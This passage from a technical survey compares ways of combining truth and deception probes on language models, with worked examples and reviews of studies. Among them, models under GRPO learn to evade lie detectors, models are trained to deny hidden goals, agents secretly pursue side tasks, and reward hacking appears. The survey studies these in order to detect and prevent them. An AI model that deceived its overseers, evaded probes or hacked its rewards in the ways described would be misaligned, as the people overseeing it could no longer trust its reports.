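An invented example shows how much selection matters. Each statement has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each of five probes gives the statement a raw score, not a probability, equal to the true value plus the probe's own independent standard normal error. The first column of figures gives the average error on an unselected statement. The other columns describe the highest-scoring of 100 statements.

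| Rule | Average error, no selection | True value, best of 100 | Score, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | 0 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| Mean of five | 0 | 2.29 | 2.75 |
| Minimum of five | −1.163 | about 2.1 | about 1.85 |

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. A single probe's score has variance 2, half from the true value and half from the error, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of that is error, so the true value averages 1.77. Averaging five probes cuts the error variance to 0.2. The highest score then averages 2.51 × √1.2 = 2.75, and the true value averages 2.75/1.2 = 2.29. The figures for the minimum are approximate because they treat its error as normally distributed, with a variance of 0.45.

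If nothing selects for the probes' errors, the minimum is too low. With selection, choosing by the mean still gives the better statement, but the mean score is 0.46 too high, while the minimum is about 0.2 too low. The mean is therefore better here for finding the best statement, though a reader who wants a score that doesn't overstate the truth might prefer the minimum.

The minimum avoids overstatement only because its downward bias happens to offset the upward bias from selection. The downward bias stays at 1.163 however many statements there are, while the upward bias grows with the number of statements. By the same approximation, the two cancel at about 700 statements, and beyond that the minimum overstates too. If the probes share errors, the two cancel at far fewer statements. When any two probes' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the minimum already overstates the best of 100 statements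 by about 0.4, and the mean overstates it by 1.06.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this example means dividing the mean score by 1.2, so 2.75 becomes 2.29. This removes the overstatement, however many statements there were, without changing which one is chosen. The adjustment can also improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If one statement scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, the adjusted scores are 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the second statement now ranks higher.

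For probes that give probabilities, this adjustment amounts to calibration. Calibrated scores stay accurate even when someone selects the high ones, as long as the statements come from the population used for calibration. The main advantage of taking the minimum is that it can be done without knowing the population or the size of the errors.

### When the minimum also chooses better

The mean works better when the probes' errors are normally distributed, but the minimum can work better, even for choosing, when the errors are rare, large and in one direction. Suppose the five probes are exact, except that each independently overrates 2% of statements by 10 points. The true values are again standard normal, and a reader again keeps the highest-scoring of 100 statements.

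A single probe will overrate at least one of the 100 statements 87% of the time, and the reader will then almost always pick an overrated one. Overall, the chosen statement's true value averages about 0.8. Taking the mean of the five probes reduces one probe's error to 2 points, but about ten of the 100 statements are overrated by at least that much, and the true value of the choice averages about 1.45. The minimum overrates a statement only if all five probes do, which happens to about three statements in a billion, so it finds the statement with the highest true value, which averages 2.51.

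If each probe instead underrates 2% of statements by 10 points, the minimum is wrong about nearly 10% of statements, but the statement it selects is hardly worse, with an average true value of about 2.47. The reader loses about ten candidates and picks the best of the remaining 90. Someone scoring a single statement, however, would have a nearly 10% chance of getting a score 10 points too low. Picking the highest score favors overrated statements and passes over underrated ones, so a rule that replaces upward errors with downward ones is much better suited to searching many statements than to scoring one.

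Which example fits truth probes better depends on how their errors on false statements are distributed. Average accuracy does not measure this, because two probes can be equally accurate even if one makes many small errors and the other makes a few very large ones.

### Four uses of a probe

Someone who reads the score of one answer does little or no selecting, but acting only on high scores is a mild form of selection. In the normal example, statements with a single-probe score above 2 have an average score of 2.64 and an average true value of 1.32. Calibration corrects this overestimate, and the reader can check the calibration on labeled statements similar to the one in question.

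A probe can go out of date even if people only read its scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe through reinforcement learning on a coding reward, in training that did not target the probe. The probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but only to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint. Such a decline is a reason to refit the probe, but not a reason to expect its scores to be too high.

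Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers is directly subject to the optimizer's curse, and selection for the probe's errors gets stronger as the number of answers grows. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to choose among a language model's attempts to correct or retract its own false claims. They first took a vote across the attempts to decide whether to correct or retract, then chose the attempt that scored highest on the probe for that action. The success rate kept rising up to 256 attempts, with no sign of the decline that overoptimization causes. At 256 attempts, it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the same model graded the attempts in words. One reason may be that Prasad and colleagues had checked the probes' calibration, though they did not test this explanation. In the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, the minimum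 had almost no advantage over the mean.

When a developer rewards a model for high probe scores, the search for high scores continues over many training steps. This use of probes most resembles the reward-model experiments, so their evidence for pessimism applies best here.

The last use is reading scores from a model that has learned to shape its answers, for instance to please evaluators. As in the first use, the reader sees one answer, but earlier training may have favored answers that look true to people and perhaps to probes. Nobody can then apply Smith and Winkler's adjustment with confidence, because the amount of selection is unknown. The lie detectors' much worse performance on models trained to have hidden beliefs is a reason for caution, although that training did not target the detectors.

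The minimum rule's guarantee holds in all four uses, but the best probe can accept more false statements as the selection gets stronger. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary statements is a poor guide to the rate among answers that a search produces.

### Probes as training signals for honesty

Developers can use a probe in training either by adding its score to the training objective or by letting it influence the labels. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took the first approach, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to lower dishonesty probes' scores on its own answers, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. After each update, they trained the probes further on the changed model, using the original labeled examples.

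The honesty test used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states when asked plainly. The original model was honest on 47% of them. Training against one linear probe per layer raised this to 63%, training against 16 linear probes per layer raised it to 75%, and training against 16 non-linear probes raised it to 70%. The trained models kept at least 95% of their performance on three general benchmarks.

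The 16-probe detector treats text as dishonest if any one probe flags it. This is equivalent to judging the text by its lowest truth score, so the result is encouraging for the minimum rule. However, the training objective was slightly different, since it summed the violations of all 16 probes instead of using only the worst. Libon and colleagues did not train against the average of the 16, so the gain could come from having more probes rather than from the minimum rule.

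For each method, Libon and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest MASK honesty out of as many as 30, apparently measured on the same 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, so picking the best checkpoint inflates all the trained models' results somewhat, but not the original model's. This is another case of the optimizer's curse. The improvement over the original model is too large to explain this way, but the 12-point gap between using one linear probe and using 16 is less certain.

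Their harmlessness experiments give more mixed evidence for larger ensembles. When the probes were refitted during training, 16 non-linear probes reduced harmful answers more than a single linear probe did on both models tested. But varying the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64 on one of those models hardly changed the trade-off between safety and usefulness. When the probes stayed fixed, harmful answers fell only modestly, and 16 probes did no better than one. Training on a probe's score can also make the probe stop tracking what it measured, although Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found in most of their settings that a probe refitted to the trained model recovered the concept.

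*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) takes the second approach and uses a probe only to influence labels. Its dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. A linear probe flags suspected lies for an expensive, reliable labeler, and a cheap labeler handles the rest. The simulated cheap labeler prefers an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so training rewards lies that the probe misses.

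Deception rates depended on how much the training method let the model explore. With DPO, which learns from existing responses, they stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates and scores new responses during training, they exceeded 85% in the worst cases. GRPO still produced honest models when the probe caught a large enough share of lies or when the KL penalty was strong enough. A probe that is adequate under weak selection can therefore fail under strong selection.

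In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. When they set the probe's threshold to catch 99% of lies in the labeling data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. They ran the largest model with only one random seed and kept all the models close to their starting points, so the trend might not hold under much stronger optimization.

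When probes were trained on a different dataset, MASK, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models. Taking the minimum of several truth probes has a similar effect to setting a strict threshold. These experiments support strict flagging, but a developer can also get that by changing the threshold of a single probe.

False alarms also matter less in training than in a report. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a cheaper version in which every flagged response got a low reward, including the truthful ones. This version led to about as little undetected deception as the original, even in a test where roughly half of the truthful responses were flagged. A model can still learn from the truthful responses that aren't flagged, but a person who asks about one true statement and gets a low score learns something false or nothing.

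### Probes as rewards for factuality

Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on probe scores. Probes first located claims in the model's text that were likely to be false. The model then retracted or corrected each one, and other probes scored the result to provide the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, had supplied the labels for fitting the probes.

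The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that did not come from a more truthful model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text influence what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

The 10-point figure is the best measure of the change in the model's unprompted answers. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve by making fewer claims. By contrast, in the summarization experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues, rewarding factual consistency led to shorter and vaguer summaries. Prasad and colleagues also used a separate reward for staying on topic and saying something substantive, which may have helped prevent this.

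The reward probes gave almost the same results when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, so optimization of this strength did not noticeably exploit them. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes the probes learned from Gemini would count as successes. The experiment had no ensemble of reward probes for the same task, so it can't show whether taking the minimum would have helped or made the model too cautious.

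### Whether early caution makes later exploitation worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three settings of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on the mean score of three small reward models, and tracked how accurately it solved school mathematics problems.

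Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods in which the reward had grown more than the accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. They attribute the increase to a chain of effects in which a high β makes the model's answers less varied, these answers fall where the reward models disagree, and training exploits the disagreement.

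The evidence for this is weak. Three conditions would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The entropies, which measure how varied the model's outputs are, were all about 0.81 to 0.82 before the second stage, so the first step in the proposed explanation is barely detectable. The derivation in the paper's appendix has entropy rising with β, the opposite of the claim it is meant to support. Disagreement between the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09.

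The penalty for drifting during the second stage also grew with β, so the comparison changed two things at once. The damage measure is unstable, and it ignores all negative gaps between reward and accuracy. The gap was negative for most of the training. It reached about −3 million at the lowest β, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero.

Even if this result were solid, it would be little evidence about the minimum rule, because the first stage was cautious only in staying close to a starting model, and the second stage used the mean of the reward models. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs more settings, models and tasks. A direct test for probes would train one copy of a model against the mean of a set of probes and another against the minimum, with the same drift penalty, and compare the truth of their answers using labels from outside the ensemble.

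## Experiments that combined several truth probes

A literature search found no experiment that compares the minimum, the mean and an interval as ways of reporting the scores of several truth or deception probes. Researchers who combined such probes have mostly added up the scores, taken a vote or picked one probe. They tested the result on fixed sets of statements or transcripts and did not train a model to raise the combined score. The main exception is Libon and colleagues, who trained against 16 dishonesty probes but did not compare their approach with using an average.

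### Adding up label-free predictors

Canavan and colleagues searched for many features because the most salient one may not be truth, and they hoped that truth would be among them. The minimum rule is most tempting in this situation, and its guarantee also requires that truth be among the features. But Canavan and colleagues did not test the minimum. They combined the predictors with weighted sums, in which the other predictors can outweigh the one that tracks truth.

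The ensembles contained 128 or 256 linear probes. Some used random directions, and others used the principal components of the differences between the activations for the "true" and "false" versions of each claim. The first component is the direction along which these differences vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

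The weights came from one of two procedures:

1. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. If a new probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training statements, it gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its scores.
2. Easy-data weighting tests each probe on labeled comparisons of two numbers. It measures the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).

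Under the second procedure, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. Even so, if one of 128 probes reaches 0.9 and the rest are at chance, that probe gets only 30% of the total weight. Consensus weighting is weak when most probes track a feature unrelated to truth. A truth-tracking probe will then agree with them about half the time, so whether it gets a weight of 1 or −1 is nearly random.

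The probes' scores also had different spreads. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling them to equal variance so that a few probes would not dominate the sum, but this worsened performance on the one dataset where they tested it. Unequal spreads would be a bigger problem when taking the minimum, because the lowest raw score would tend to come from whichever probe varies most.

#### Features more salient than truth

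In the first set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a line to the prompt in which a professor endorsed the answer from one randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual tense changed it by less than 2.

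The principal-component ensembles' best result came on LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking site. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political stance. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every other method gave answers that matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. So combining many components can avoid tracking an irrelevant feature that the most prominent component tracks.

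The principal-component ensembles did not repeat that success on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the ensembles' answers matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. Almost every other method failed in the same way. Someone without labels could not have told which of the two datasets the ensembles had handled well.

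#### Unbalanced training data

The second challenge was a training set in which nearly every example had the same label. If every claim is correct, subtracting the average activations, as is usual, can remove information about truth along with information about the final word.

The more realistic of the two tests used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. The probes had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the ensembles exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A single probe trained only on the labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute weak results even on balanced data to salient features such as answer length.

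A probe could partly separate the dataset's safe sequences from its malicious ones by authorship, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. If every member of an ensemble used this shortcut, the ensemble's score on this test would overstate how well it detects malicious sequences.

In mathematics, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better, while probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. Canavan and colleagues had expected both kinds of one-sided training to reduce performance.

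#### Questions without an answer

The third challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political claims in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues defined

relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all scores)

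where the two kinds of statement count equally in the denominator. Suppose a method scores correct solutions at 0.9 and incorrect ones at 0.1, in equal numbers. Its relative confidence then depends on how it scores the political claims:

| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 50% |
| All at 0.1 | 67% |
| All at 0.5 | 100% |

All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. One prompting method labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

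The middle row shows the scores the minimum would produce if at least one probe rejected each political claim. The minimum would then beat the methods tested, but a reader would take its low scores to mean that the claims are false. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would describe the probes' disagreement better. Canavan and colleagues did not measure the disagreement within their ensembles, so it is unknown whether real probes disagree enough on such claims to produce a wide interval.

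### Averaging across layers

The closest work to a comparison of combination rules uses probes that read different layers of the same model. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer and compared three ways of using the scores: keeping the best layer, taking the plain mean of all layers, and taking a weighted sum with fitted weights. They used labeled statements and six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

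The fitted weights came from Fisher's linear discriminant. Let d be the list of gaps between the layers' average scores for true and false statements, and let Σ be the covariance of the scores within the two groups. The quality of a set of weights w is

J = (w · d)² / (wᵀ Σ w)

and the best weights are Σ⁻¹d. If the difference between the combined scores of a true and a false statement is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(√(J/2)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

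A hypothetical example with two layers shows why the weights may not matter much. True statements score on average 1.0 higher than false ones at the first layer and 0.8 higher at the second. Within each group, the scores at both layers have a standard deviation of 1. The table uses a normal approximation to add the minimum, which Guo and colleagues did not include in this comparison.

| Rule | AUROC, uncorrelated errors | AUROC, correlation of 0.5 |
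|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Mean | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Best possible weights | 0.817 | 0.773 |
| Minimum | about 0.78 | about 0.75 |

The mean performs nearly as well as the best weights in both columns. The minimum gains less than the mean from the second layer, and at a correlation of 0.5 it ranks statements slightly worse than the first layer alone. The example assumes that both layers carry the same signal, which favors averaging.

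The real results showed the same pattern for the rules that Guo and colleagues tested. Averaging all layers predicted truth better than using the single layer chosen on the training data. Replacing the plain mean with fitted weights changed AUROC by at most 0.72 points on a scale of 100, and the differences between layers mostly repeated information that the mean already contained. With less training data, the fitted weights performed worse unless the researchers regularized the covariance estimate.

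Guo and colleagues then compared the mean with other detection methods on four benchmarks. Three consist of the labeled statements, and the fourth, TruthfulQA, tested whether the methods could detect factual errors in the model's own answers. For TruthfulQA, the mean was computed before the model wrote its answers. Across the six models and four benchmarks, the mean had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 cases. This is good evidence for combining layers, but AUROC measures ranking over all statements. A rule that accepted fewer confident falsehoods but rejected many truths could have a lower AUROC and still suit a cautious reader.

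Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also used averaging in *Telling FIBS*, the largest study of falsehood probes. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether they contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They trained separate probes at six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, with one ensemble of linear probes and another of small neural networks.

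To check an AI agent's actions, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer "No.", then did the same with "Yes." The ensemble's score is

average over layers of [σ(score with the lie) − σ(score with the truthful answer)]

where "No." counts as the lie. The subtraction cancels anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally. It is a practical version of comparing each probe's score with its score for a reference statement. The researchers dropped a layer only if its training loss was 0.6 or more, where guessing gives 0.69, and all six layers passed.

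These scores measure falsehood, so the highest score from any layer is equivalent to the lowest truth score. If one layer returns 0.9 and the other five return 0.1, the average is 0.23 and the cautious score is 0.9. An operator who used the average could miss a lie that only one layer detects.

On transcripts in which an agent pursued a hidden side task, most probes for the largest models had AUROCs above 0.90. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two ensembles with two larger, joint probes that read all six layers together. With the agent Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, the neural-network ensemble 0.94 and both joint probes 0.98. On the other larger models, all four AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. At a false-alarm rate of 1% with Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble detected the largest share of the steps after the side task began.

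This comparison doesn't show how much averaging six layers improves on using one. It also doesn't show the separate benefit of reading the layers jointly, because the joint probes read many tokens and the ensembles read only one. The agents followed instructions to pursue the side task and weren't trained to evade the probes, so the results provide little evidence about strong selection.

The same study improves on the earlier lie-detector results for models with hidden beliefs. It tested one of its joint probes, trained on the new dataset, on eight models that had learned to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the study by Cooney. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, and its lowest was 0.63. These gains came with far more training data and a larger probe, so a better probe may help more than a better way of combining weak ones. However, the model's own probabilities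 for answering "Yes" or "No" did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

### Voting among attention heads

Voting doesn't require the members' scores to share a scale, because it counts only each member's top answer. Without training any probes, *NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a vote among a model's attention heads, the parallel components of each layer that gather information from earlier words. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, it measured the norm, or length, of each head's output vector at the last token.

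They used 30 labeled questions to find out which heads' norms tracked the right answer and whether a large or a small norm indicated it. Roughly the best 15% of heads then voted on new questions. On TruthfulQA, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own output probabilities | 53.9% |
| Average of the 251 voting heads, used alone | 41% |
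| Best single head, identified with hindsight | 69.8% |
| Majority vote | 78.1% |

The vote beat the best single head by 8 points, even though identifying that head would have required the test answers. A unanimity rule, the counterpart of the minimum, would have done poorly here. Any one of hundreds of weak heads could veto an answer, so the rule would reject nearly every answer. It also can't be right more often than the least accurate head, which was right on only about 26% of the questions.

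Ho and colleagues also found that accuracy rose most when the voters' errors were weakly correlated. They grouped the voters into six clusters by the similarity of their errors. Removing voters evenly from all clusters reduced accuracy less than removing one whole cluster after another. This agrees with the results on reward models, where separate pretraining mattered more than the combination rule.

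Deleting the full stop at the end of each answer cut accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and by 35 on a science dataset. Many of the voting heads evidently depended on that token, and voting can't correct for a problem that affects most of them at once.

### Choosing one probe or mixing in the model's answer

Some methods train several probes and discard all but one. Contrast-consistent search keeps the run with the lowest loss. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the label-free probe with the most confident predictions, measured by the sum of |p − 0.5| over the statements. The discarded probes don't affect the answer, so it doesn't show whether the probes disagreed. Confidence is also a poor sign of truth, because a probe can be just as confident about an irrelevant feature.

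Choosing works better when someone knows what kind of falsehood to expect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, each pair aimed at a type of deception such as bluffing or concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets of responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

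| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 23 probes. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is real if the type of deception is known in advance.

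Natarajan and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of specialized probes might do better than one universal detector. If each probe catches a different kind of lie, the obvious rule is to flag a response when any probe flags it, which is another form of the minimum rule. But false alarms accumulate across probes. If 23 probes each independently flag 1% of honest responses, together they will flag 21%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 1 honest response in 2,300.

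Some of the probes can also do worse than chance, depending on the dataset. On one set of questions about known facts, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually gave the honest response a higher deception score than the deceptive one. Including it in the ensemble would flag more honest responses as deceptive.

An ensemble can also include the model's own answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) averaged a probe's probability with the model's stated probability, using a weight chosen on 500 labeled examples. This improved on the probe alone in four of six cases. The largest gain was for GPT-J on science questions, where the model was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the weighted average 90.5%. GPT-J's gains on the other two datasets were 0.2 and 0.3 points.

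Most disagreements between probe and model in that study arose when one of them had low confidence. An average handles such cases well because the more confident source has more influence. The minimum would take the lower score, even if it came from a source with little information about the statement.

### Models with a known rival to truth

The missing comparison needs examples labelled with both the correct answer and a plausible rival answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such data for 12 tasks in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. Each example has a correct label and Bob's label, so a researcher can tell which label a probe's output matches.

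Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still tracked the truth on Bob's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. On this harder test, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions without labels. The label-free method can therefore easily produce probes that may have learned something other than truth.

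Mallen and colleagues also combined probes from all the layers. They recorded the pattern of scores across layers on Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new pattern was from it. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A large distance is a sign that the model's answer may be untruthful, but it doesn't show whether the statement is true, so the method would suit a system that abstains.

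A test of the minimum could start with two probes, one trained on the correct labels and one on Bob's. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. If both probes learned their labels perfectly, they would give these scores:

| Claim | Truth probe | Bob probe | Minimum | Mean | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 25 = 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 31 + 25 = 66 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
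| 31 + 25 = 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

No sum can satisfy both probes, so the minimum rejects every claim, including the true ones. The mean doesn't distinguish the correct sum from Bob's either. The interval at least separates the two disputed claims from the one both probes reject, so a person could then check the disputed ones.

The minimum would do better on other tasks. In one, the model judges whether a second sentence contradicts the first, and Bob says it does whenever the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". Bob is often right by accident, so the minimum would accept some true claims and reject Bob's false ones. A fair experiment would include both kinds of task, use several imperfect probes for each labeling, and count false acceptances and missed truths under every rule. Repeating it on the highest-scoring of 100 claims would measure how much selection changes the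 ranking of the rules.
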